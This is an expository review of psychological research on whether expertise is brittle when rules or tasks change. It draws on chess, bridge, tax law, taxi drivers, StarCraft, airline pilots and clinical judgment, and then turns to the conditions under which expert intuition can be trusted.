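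Bilalić and colleagues object that none of this shows experts being inflexible at what they are expert in, since someone who knows a lot about baseball may be an expert in a baseball quiz but not in word puzzles. They make the same objection to studies in which bridge players had to cope with changed rules. Wiley herself had said that she wasn't testing experts within their own domain. The fans she tested weren't necessarily experts on baseball either, since 15 out of 45 on a knowledge test was enough to put someone in the high-knowledge group.

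The objection is right, but the result still matters. Baseball knowledge made people do worse than those who knew less about the game, which is negative transfer. The chess experiments didn't show this. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the smothered-mate position to players below candidate master, they all missed the short mate too. On the harder positions in the second experiment, such players did far worse than candidate masters. The familiar solution made experts play much worse than they otherwise could, but never worse than weaker players.

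### More expertise, less fixation

Within chess, stronger players were less prone to fixation. The smothered-mate position did not reduce grandmasters' success, but it cut international masters' success by half, masters' by 82% and candidate masters' to zero. In percentage points, the effect looks smaller among average players, but only because they couldn't find the short mate in the first place.

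Practice teaches players to tell similar positions apart, but it also makes skills automatic, and an automatic response is hard to stop. There were therefore good theoretical reasons to expect stronger players to have more trouble setting aside a familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues argue, however, that the best players know so many patterns in such detail that even a rare solution comes to mind quickly. They see a parallel in a study of bushfire experts, where all but the most senior expert made opposite predictions about how the same fire would spread when the context changed.

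These results don't prove that training cures fixation. The researchers compared different people at different ranks, and people who are flexible to begin with may be more likely to become grandmasters. The short mate was probably also more familiar to grandmasters than to candidate masters, which would make the test easier for them. The third experiment used only specialists in one opening to reduce this problem, but it had just 12 players.

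If Bilalić and colleagues are right, further expertise helps when it makes the better solution easier to think of. More years of chess can make a three-move checkmate easier to think of, but more years of watching baseball would not help bring "glass" to mind and might make "home" even harder to ignore.

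## Are experts hurt more than beginners when the rules change?

Rule changes sometimes hurt experts more than beginners, but the evidence is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. The chess players who fixated on smothered mate were playing by familiar rules, and the strongest of them fixated least. New rules are a harder test because they make some of an expert's knowledge wrong. Reviewers disagree about how experts fare. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, refers to "abundant evidence" that experts are less flexible than novices, but Bilalić and colleagues found the evidence "sparse and unconvincing" both that experts are inflexible and that they are flexible.

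### Bridge with new rules

The most famous experiment used bridge, a card game in which players bid on how many rounds they will win and then play out the cards. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play modified versions of the game against a computer. Some of the changes were on the surface and others were deep. Renaming the suits would be a surface change, and a new rule about who plays first in each round would be a deep one. Wiley describes the version that troubled the experts as having a new bidding procedure.

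Bilalić and colleagues report that experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, whereas changes in appearance impaired novices more. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2021) cites Sternberg and Frensch's *On Being an Expert* (1992) for the stronger claim that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change. The two accounts are compatible if a change in appearance doesn't count as a rule change. If it does, they conflict, and the more specific account is probably safer.

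The experts still beat the novices in the modified game, so this is partial transfer. The finding concerns the size of the loss, and it is less surprising than it sounds. The invented birdwatcher, for example, lost 25 points more than the novice, and her lead shrank by the same 25 points, from 40 to 15. These two numbers always match:

expert's loss − novice's loss = old lead − new lead

If experts lose more points than novices when the rules change, their lead narrows. Any change that makes some of the experts' special knowledge useless will tend to narrow the lead, because novices never had that knowledge. This can happen even if the experts are perfectly flexible.

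The usual explanation of the bridge result is that long practice had made the experts' procedures automatic, so they struggled to produce new ones. On this account, an old bidding habit that a player can't suppress does more harm than having no habit. But comparing how much experts' and novices' performance drops can't separate this interference from the loss of useful knowledge. An expert doing worse than a novice under the new rules would be clearer evidence of interference.

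### A new tax law

In 1991 Garry Marchant and colleagues reported three experiments comparing experienced tax practitioners with students on introductory tax courses. Participants read about a law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. According to Wiley, the practitioners were less likely than the students to apply the new information correctly. Trinh adds that the new rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning and lowered their performance, while the students learned quickly and improved.

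This is negative transfer, so it is stronger evidence of rigidity than the bridge experiment. It is also closer to working life, since governments change tax law. The practitioners had presumably allowed such deductions many times, and the students had much less to unlearn.

But the participants had only just read about the law. An accountant at work can look up a new rule, practise it on several clients and ask a colleague to check the result. The experiments show that an old rule can override a new one at first, but not that practitioners keep making the mistake. The law also contradicted something the participants already knew. If it had extended a familiar principle instead, their experience might well have helped them.

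### Tilted glasses

A third well-known result has not held up. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt gave waitresses and bartenders a task devised by the developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, in which people judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The surface always stays level, but the waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks.

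Hecht and Proffitt suggested that the servers could not set aside their usual way of picturing a drink, which helps them carry it without spilling, when the task required them to imagine the glass tipping. In 1997 Ross Vasta and colleagues repeated the study with better controls and found the opposite, that people with more experience of handling liquids did better. The following year, Wiley still included the original finding in a list of cases in which novices outperform experts.

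Even if the result had held up, it would have been weak evidence about changed rules. Only the question was new to the servers, since water behaves the same way in a psychology test as in a bar.

### A new district in London

London's taxi drivers had no trouble learning a new town, but they struggled with new streets in their own city. Licensed drivers often train for four years and have to learn more than 25,000 streets. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) compared 20 of them with 18 other men from Greater London of similar age, schooling and reasoning ability. Everyone watched a film of two overlapping routes through Blackrock, an unfamiliar town near Dublin, four times.

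The drivers were better than the other men at putting landmarks in the order a walker would pass them, and they drew fuller maps. They were no better at recognising scenes from the town or at judging which landmarks were closest together. The other men learned the two routes but were less able to work out how the routes fitted together.

In a separate session, the drivers saw photographs of two routes through London. The researchers told them that many buildings had collapsed and that parts of the area were newly rebuilt. The "new" streets, which made up 53% of the material, were really in Bath. The drivers again viewed the routes four times and then drew a map. The table shows the average share of each kind of feature that people included on their maps.

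| Feature | Other men, Blackrock | Drivers, Blackrock | Drivers, familiar London | Drivers, new London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road segments | 34% | 57% | 69% | 34% |
| Road junctions | 33% | 54% | 55% | 32% |
| Landmarks | 31% | 43% | 37% | 29% |

The drivers recognised photographs of the new London streets about as well as scenes from Blackrock, but they had trouble connecting the new streets to the old ones. "I couldn't link the old with the new," one driver said. Three major junctions joined the two areas, and the average driver drew only one.

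On these three measures, the drivers reproduced about as much of new London as the other men did of Blackrock. Their advantage in learning a layout seems to have disappeared when the new streets had to fit into a city they already knew. This looks like a failure to transfer, but the comparison is loose because the two tests used different places, and one used film while the other used photographs. Woollett and Maguire did not give the other men the London test, because those men did not know the city well enough for a fair comparison. The study therefore can't show that experts lost more than beginners would have.

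The published figures also look inconsistent. The drivers averaged 8.57 road segments on the whole London map but 9.65 on its familiar part alone, so either one figure is wrong or the researchers scored the two differently.

Woollett and Maguire compare the drivers' difficulty to the Einstellung effect, saying that memories of the old streets competed with memories of the new ones. If this interference grew with experience, the longest-serving drivers should have done worst. But the drivers' experience, which ranged from six months to 25 years, did not correlate significantly with any of the scores. With only 20 drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

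Four viewings are also very little practice compared with a driver's career. Drivers deal with roadworks and new traffic systems every day, and they usually stay in the job for decades. Several said the test reminded them of the opening of Canary Wharf, a new district that taxi drivers found very difficult and learned their way around only after a long time.

### Two theories of transfer cost

Thompson and colleagues describe two theories with opposite predictions about whether experts or novices lose more when the rules change. The first, maximal adaptation, comes from work by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Andreas Lehmann. On this theory, practice fits people more and more closely to the exact conditions of their task, and experts come to rely on small regularities that novices don't notice. A change that removes those regularities should therefore hurt experts more.

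In the second theory, from Daniel Kimball and Keith Holyoak, people transfer a skill when the old and new tasks require the same abilities and they recognise this. Experts understand their domain well enough to see which methods still apply and which to drop, so a rule change should hurt them less than it hurts beginners. In an earlier version by Mary Gick and Holyoak, people also try old methods on a task that looks familiar, and they fail badly if its structure is different. Experts should make this mistake less often, because their knowledge follows the structure more closely.

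The taxi drivers' success in Blackrock fits the similarity theory, since the town was unfamiliar but required the same skill at joining routes into a map. The tax experiments fit it poorly, because the practitioners, who knew the subject best, were the ones who misapplied the new law.

Kilov offers a more speculative explanation of why a small change might hurt experts more than beginners. A computer program can become brittle when many of its parts depend on one component that accepts only certain inputs. Expert skills may also rest on simpler skills, so that a change to one of these disrupts everything built on it. Beginners have built less on those simpler skills, so the same change would disrupt less. If so, the damage depends on which part of a skill the change affects, as well as on how large the change looks.

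The two theories may not apply equally to every expert. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's organised knowledge of a domain. He argues that it depends on people's surroundings and what they pay attention to, as well as their expertise. Trinh explains that Dane proposed two ways experts could stay flexible: working in a changing environment or paying more attention to tasks outside their field. Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had tested either proposal.

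Trinh's own study examined differences in attitude among a small sample of healthcare professionals. Among those who described themselves as humble, others saw the more expert ones as more flexible. But a reputation for flexibility is weaker evidence than performance on a changed task.

### Updates to a video game

Thompson and colleagues tested the two theories on StarCraft 2, in which players build economies and armies in real time and try to destroy each other's. They collected 81,655 one-on-one games from 107 players, totaling about 20,000 hours. They measured performance by how quickly players acted after moving their view to a new part of the map, which earlier research had found to predict skill well. They converted this to a scale from 1, the weakest league, to 8, the professional level.

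The first change they studied was an expansion released in March 2013, which added seven new kinds of unit and made many old strategies less effective. Only 32 players had enough games both before and after it. For each player, the researchers fitted one trend line to the games before the expansion and another to the games after it. They compared the two lines' predictions for the first game after the expansion.

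The predictions were almost the same. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average difference, excluded changes of 0.4 of a league or more. More experienced players lost neither more nor less than others, but a sample of 32 could reliably detect only a strong relationship.

The second change was larger. Before each match, players choose one of three "races", which have different units, buildings and ways of producing them. Most players strongly prefer one race, and only 18 had played enough games with another to be useful. Switching lowered their scores by about 0.26 of a league, which is small compared with a typical score of about 5.

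Experienced players' performance dropped slightly less when they switched. Each additional 1,000 games, or about 250 hours of play, reduced the drop by 0.12 of a league, so 2,000 games would remove most of it. This favours the similarity theory, but only weakly, because the researchers had counted games of every type as experience. The benefit of experience disappeared when they counted only one-on-one games against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system.

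The transfer is strong, but the measure may have missed an important kind of failure because it records how fast players act, not whether they choose well. A player who quickly carried out an outdated plan would score as highly as one who quickly carried out a good plan. The tax practitioners made this kind of mistake, and measuring their speed would not have revealed it. The sample also had few real beginners, since even the below-average players had about 250 hours of experience each. And players chose when to switch races, so they may have avoided the switches that would have gone worst.

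Thompson and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that playing the game trains people to cope with change. Its developers constantly strengthen some methods of play and weaken others, whereas the rules of chess rarely change. This agrees with Dane's suggestion about changing environments. Testing the explanation would require a comparison with experts in a more stable game.

Transfer from the original StarCraft was much less clear. Among 93 players, years of experience with that game did not correlate significantly with performance in their first few competitive games of StarCraft 2. The correlation was .16, with a confidence interval from −.05 to .35, so a modest benefit remains possible.

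### When a changed game becomes a new one

Bilalić and colleagues object to the bridge experiment much as they do to the baseball puzzles. They argue that changing the rules creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts, and that bartenders are experts in serving drinks, not in judging water levels.

Nobody in the bridge experiment had years of practice at the modified game, so the objection is partly right. But the experts still played it better than the beginners, so much of their skill must have carried over, which would be hard to explain if the game were entirely new.

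Kilov defines a domain roughly as the set of situations that people can reach by following the rules. If the rules change enough, people can lose their status as experts even though their abilities stay the same. But he adds that not every change creates a new domain, since the rules of chess have changed over time. Whether bridge with modified rules is still bridge is therefore a matter of degree.

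The objection that new rules create a different domain is weaker for people whose work includes keeping up with change. Tax practitioners are supposed to apply this year's law, and London taxi drivers to know this year's streets. An accountant who disallowed nothing under the new law would therefore have made a mistake within their own domain.

A loss outside the domain can still show brittleness. The domain's boundary matters more for deciding how much of the loss to excuse. If new rules excuse a bridge expert's losses, they should also excuse a chess program's losses when bishops are made to move like knights.

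### How well the claim stands

The claim that experts suffer more than beginners is not well supported as a general rule. In the bridge experiment, experts' performance dropped more than beginners' after deep changes, but this does not show that they ended up playing worse than beginners. The tax experiments provide the best evidence that experts can fall behind beginners, and the StarCraft results give no sign that more experience makes people more vulnerable.

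It is more plausible that experts are most at risk when a new rule contradicts one they follow from habit, the situation still looks familiar, and they have had little time to practise. The tax practitioners faced all three conditions. How long such a disadvantage lasts is unknown. Finding out would mean following experts and true beginners from their first attempts under a new rule until both groups had mastered it.

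## How far does expertise carry beyond the tasks it was trained on?

Expertise carries over well to tasks that use the same knowledge, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the tasks become less alike. Psychologists call transfer to similar tasks "near" and transfer to dissimilar tasks "far", although they have no agreed line between the two. The bridge and tax experiments changed the rules, but expertise can also fall short when the rules stay the same and the task differs from what the expert has practised.

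### Unfamiliar chess openings

Strong chess players specialise in a few openings, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. In 2009 Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked experts with different specialities to recall positions and solve problems from their own openings and from others.

In their own openings, chess players performed about as well as players rated 200 points higher. A grandmaster outside her speciality would therefore choose moves about as well as a master. By the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24% of the points. Players also examined fewer moves, and followed them further ahead, in their own openings than in unfamiliar ones.

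This is partial transfer, and the loss is a third as large as the one smothered mate caused. Players can often steer a game towards openings they know, so their ratings probably overstate how well they would handle a position someone else picked.

### Emergencies that don't follow the drill

Airline pilots regularly practise handling emergencies, but they usually know which one is coming. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

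*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the three emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The correct response to each was the same as in training, so the change was superficial. Geven's explanation is that drills leave out recognition. A pilot who knows an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure but not recognising it.

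In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues noted that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team gave 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, so the pilot has to push the nose down. All 20 had practised this recovery shortly beforehand.

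In one run, the pilots knew a stall was coming. In the other, they believed they had moved on to an experiment about motion illusions, and just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to rate their nausea on a scale placed near the throttle. Half the pilots did the surprise run first. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots did each part of the recovery correctly.

| Part of the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
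|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before making other strong movements | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots did worse when surprised and none did better, but all recovered safely. Their first response took 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, though some of the delay came from looking away from the instruments. Many had also made mistakes when they expected the stall, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fuller training would have prevented the drop in performance. The 747 pilots are evidence against this, since they had performed perfectly in the familiar version.

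This kind of error can end in a crash. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled the nose up during an unexpected stall, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses*. The same article puts the recent rate of fatal accidents at 0.14 per million flights, down from 40 in 1959. But that rate is weak evidence of how pilots handle surprises, because most flights never have an emergency.

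### Seventy digits and six letters

A college student known as SF learned to repeat very long strings of random digits after hearing them once. He started at seven digits, which is about average. Chase and Ericsson (1979) report that he reached 38 after about six months of practice and 70 a year later. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) report that he eventually reached 79.

SF was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. He might store 3526, for example, as 35 minutes and 26 seconds, a plausible time for a ten-kilometre race. When the researchers switched him from digits to letters, his span fell to about six consonants, which counts as non-transfer on the scale of Thompson and colleagues. SF had learned a method for digits that did not work for consonants, and his short-term memory had not grown.

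This is a single case, but Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa found the same pattern in 1983 among Japanese masters of mental abacus calculation. The masters could remember unusually long strings of digits, but their memory for letters and the names of fruit was ordinary.

### Lessons in chess, music and memory

Makers of brain-training programs expect practice to improve working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, and expect better working memory to improve reasoning and schoolwork.

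Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* combined 41 studies of 2,375 children. The children made small to medium gains on memory tasks, with larger gains when the test was more like the training, but their reasoning and schoolwork hardly improved. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet's *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (2019) combined 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial training program, and found effects close to zero on skills unlike those trained. For children with learning disabilities, Sala and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations on memory tasks and 0.02 on tasks unlike the training.

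In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet found that children who took chess lessons outscored other children by about a third of a standard deviation on school and cognitive tests. But the comparison children had mostly continued with ordinary lessons, so the novelty of a new activity might explain the gain. A trial in 100 English primary schools, published the same year, found no benefit in mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended. For music lessons, Sala and Gobet estimated a gain of about 0.16 standard deviations, and the better-designed studies found smaller gains.

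Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory training, chess, music and video games. After they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias, the average far transfer was zero, and results varied between programs no more than chance would produce.

Defenders of training object that these averages mix good programs with bad ones and people who might benefit with people who wouldn't. Some argue that music is a special case. Scattered studies have found benefits, such as a very small and barely statistically significant gain in reasoning among healthy older adults who trained their memory. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala reply that programs can appear to differ because of sampling error alone, so anyone who thinks some of them work should first show that the differences are real. This is harder to do with small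 studies, because their statistically significant results are often false positives.

Gobet and Sala have the stronger case about the programs tested so far, although an average effect of zero can't rule out a benefit from some future program. Their evidence applies less to experts, because most of these trials gave beginners a few weeks or months of lessons, whereas a chess master has practised for many years. Comparing masters with other people wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who reason well may be more likely to take up chess and persist with it.

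### Reasoning skills that scientists share

Some skills carry over between neighbouring fields. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) compared four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who had done little or no work on memory, and 30 undergraduates. Everyone had to find out why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions, which even the memory researchers did not know in advance. They read about two possible explanations, designed experiments on a computer and received simulated results.

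Both groups of psychologists reasoned well. All ten referred to the two theories while designing their experiments, compared with 64% of the students with higher math scores and 6% of the rest. The students often broke basic rules of design, such as the rule that conditions should differ enough to matter, but no psychologist did. About a third of the students, and none of the psychologists, defended a conclusion by opinion alone.

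The social and developmental psychologists lacked knowledge specific to memory research. For example, they were less likely than the memory researchers to vary the type of memory test, and they often chose unsuitable time intervals. All four memory researchers worked out that one of the theories was wrong, but far fewer of the other psychologists did. Their general research skills carried over, but these often weren't enough to reach the right conclusion. With only ten experts, the study could have missed moderate differences in general skills.

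In a 1993 experiment that Schunn and Anderson describe, Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other specialities were as systematic as experts on the senses, but judges rated their designs much lower, apparently because the designs, though logical, were impractical.

A decade earlier, James Voss and colleagues tested a larger jump between fields. They asked people how they would raise crop production as head of the Soviet agriculture ministry. Like the Soviet specialists, political scientists who specialised in other regions spent a long time analysing the problem, but their arguments were shorter. Chemists approached it much as undergraduates did. The chemists may have had the same reasoning skills but known too little about the subject to use them.

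### Routine and adaptive experts

Some experts may cope with change better than others who are equally good at familiar work. In 1986 Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate while conditions stay the same, from adaptive experts, who understand why their methods work and can therefore modify them or invent new ones.

The distinction can become circular. If people call an expert adaptive because she coped with a change, they can't also use her adaptiveness to explain why she coped. Some researchers have measured adaptive expertise with questionnaires, but these record how people describe themselves. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed related ideas for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*. They collected many definitions of adaptability and resilience, but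 found a gap in how researchers measure resilience when airline crews face unexpected events.

In *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Edelstein and colleagues (2017) had 25 small-business owners, 49 business students and 66 psychology students run a simulated chocolate company for about two hours. The simulation had more than 1,000 variables, and participants had to work out for themselves how these affected one another. Participants generally lost money, but the owners lost least. The owners also changed their staffing and advertising most often, and people who made more changes tended to do better.

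This counts against the idea that experience makes people rigid, but it is weak evidence for a separate adaptive kind of expertise. The difference in money lost only just reached statistical significance (p = .049), and a second analysis found no reliable difference between the groups' results over time. Counting changes also doesn't show whether the changes were sensible, since a manager who panics may make many.

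A better test would give several unfamiliar tasks to experts who perform equally well on routine work. If the same people did well on all of the tasks, and general intelligence didn't explain it, adaptive expertise would be a measurable trait. The term is useful, but so far there is little evidence that such a trait exists.

### Training that widens a skill

Ordinary teaching does not reliably produce the general skills that experts share. Schunn and Anderson, in *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, gave their memory problem to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken a course in research methods and 41 who had just finished one. The second group was only modestly better, even at the most basic skills. The courses did not explicitly include many of these skills.

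The evidence for varied practice is better. In a simulator trial, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a light aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Half knew which failure was coming and practised the same one several times in a row. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. Both groups spent about 30 minutes at the controls.

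All the pilots then faced both kinds of failure in a single flight from a new airport. Nine of the ten who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The researchers had moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of light aircraft into that group to balance experience, so a difference in experience is unlikely to explain the result. But the test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

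The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, a faulty speed indicator, and on this the groups did not differ reliably. Varied practice had prepared pilots for new forms of the problems they had studied, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general.

Another trial aimed to teach pilots that general ability directly, through a four-step routine for any surprise: calm down, read out the basic flight information, form a hypothesis about the problem, then make a plan and carry it out. The trained pilots made better decisions than a control group of 12, but their immediate responses were worse, and they sometimes used the routine at the wrong moment.

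## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

An expert's intuition can be trusted when the situation contains reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Intuition here means a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without the person knowing what prompted it. People with only seconds to act, like pilots in an unexpected stall, must rely mostly on it.

Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players' memory, gave expert intuition an ordinary explanation. A cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopt his definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way as someone on the phone recognizes that a friend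 is tired. Chess masters likewise recognize patterns they have stored in memory.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein's view of intuition came from studying firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described an unusual and demanding incident, and the researchers examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently.

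At more than 80% of these points, commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suits it. Fewer than 12% of the points showed evidence that commanders had compared options side by side. The researchers had expected them to compare two options.

Klein and his colleagues call this a recognition-primed decision. Recognising the type of fire brings one plausible action to mind, which the commander then deliberately checks by imagining carrying it out. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if that fails.

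These figures rely on commanders' memories, and they show how the commanders chose, not how well they chose. The interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, so they probably didn't steer the commanders towards the result. The incidents were all out of the ordinary, which suggests that experienced commanders know enough types of fire to treat most unusual ones as versions of something familiar.

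### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions that intuition must meet to count as skill:

- The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. They call this a high-validity environment.
- People must have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

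A high-validity environment can still involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so practice can't make up for missing cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they did it, but the researchers asked about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. A few of the signs were the opposite of those that indicate infection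 in adults, so a nurse who had learned on an adult ward might misread them.

Kahneman and Klein argue that long-term political forecasting lacks valid cues. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which highly educated and experienced experts forecast political and economic events. The experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large-scale history is too complex to forecast. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

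In other cases the cues may exist, but the expert has had no chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein's example is a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structural supports. The building might well show signs that it is about to collapse, but a commander who has never seen such a fire can't know what they are. The commander's knowledge of how other burning buildings behave could lead to a convincing but wrong answer.

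### Learning the wrong lesson

People can also learn something false from experience. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before other symptoms appeared. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling the tongue, so he felt one patient's tongue after another without washing his hands. His diagnoses were always right because he was infecting the patients himself.

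The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce wicked learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to kind ones, in which it is accurate and plentiful. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) restated the distinction by comparing the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. In a kind environment, the two match, apart from random error.

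Their main example is a manager who uses a test to select job applicants. The manager never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. If the company gives new hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentoring, and the test will look better than it is. Or, without the manager knowing, the local university might lower its admission standards, so that the best candidates no longer apply. In each case, what the manager learned differs systematically from what the manager needs to know, and more experience of the same kind might not help.

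Hogarth and colleagues call an environment "kind" even if test scores are only loosely related to job performance, as long as nothing else is wrong. The manager may make more mistakes there than in some "wicked" environments, but those mistakes are due to chance.

The physician's rule worked only while he examined patients with unwashed hands. If he had started washing his hands, he would have lost his apparent skill, even though the change would have seemed irrelevant to diagnosis.

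### Clinicians against formulas

Evidence against expert intuition goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions about such things as success at college and violent behaviour. The studies compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

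In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians' judgment, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested clinicians against formulas that imitated them. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each score by a weight and added up the products, with the weights chosen to best predict that psychologist's ratings. He used no information about the correct diagnoses to build the formulas.

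For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. The table shows how closely each set of ratings matched the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Who or what made the judgment | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Formula imitating a typical psychologist | .31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
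| Formula imitating the average rating | .33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Simple formula: three scores added, two subtracted | .44 |

Goldberg's equations show why the imitation did better. The psychologists sometimes departed from their own formulas, which on average lowered their accuracy by about .072. But some departures reflected real patterns that a weighted sum can't capture, and these added back about .046. The net loss was nearly .03.

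Much of the loss probably came from inconsistency. People get tired, bored and distracted, and judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time. Averaging 29 people's ratings cancels out most of their random errors, and Goldberg's method couldn't improve on their average rating, which supports this explanation.

Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that formulas outperform clinicians even when people choose the weights by intuition.

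Kahneman and Klein deny that such results show that experts are incompetent. They argue that people do worse than formulas mainly where cues are weak, because formulas are better at finding weak cues and use them consistently. The formulas are often wrong too. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't fully excuse the psychologists in Goldberg's study. The simple formula did much better with the same questionnaire scores, so the scores contained useful information that most of the psychologists hadn't learned to use. A fairer excuse is that they had only the questionnaire, whereas clinicians usually meet their patients.

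### Skill that covers only part of a job

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) thought that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked mainly at experts in stable subjects such as physics. His review of earlier research produced two lists of professions, with three appearing on both.

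| Evidence on performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

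The lists fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Grain stays the same while an inspector looks at it, and another inspector can check the grade. An admissions officer may wait years to learn how an admitted student did, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Kahneman and Klein think that most professions belong in the last row. They call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a person has real skill at some parts of a job and little at others. A job title is therefore a poor guide to where a person's domain ends. Auditors may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

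Some of the difference between the lists may come from how researchers measured success. Those who admire expert intuition usually compare professionals with the best people in their field, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula, which is a harder test. A clinician could do much better than a novice and still do worse than a formula.

### Unlearnable tasks and misapplied skill

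An expert's intuition can fail because there was nothing to learn, or because the expert learned something that doesn't apply to the case at hand. Only the second kind of failure is brittleness, since someone who never had a skill has no performance to lose. The manager whose test worked until the university changed its standards was brittle, while one who always chose people by their looks was bad at hiring, because looks had nothing to do with how well applicants worked.

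The commander in the damaged skyscraper could also be brittle. The commander learned from years of other fires when buildings collapse, and those lessons may be wrong for this building. Whether experts notice when this happens is a separate question.

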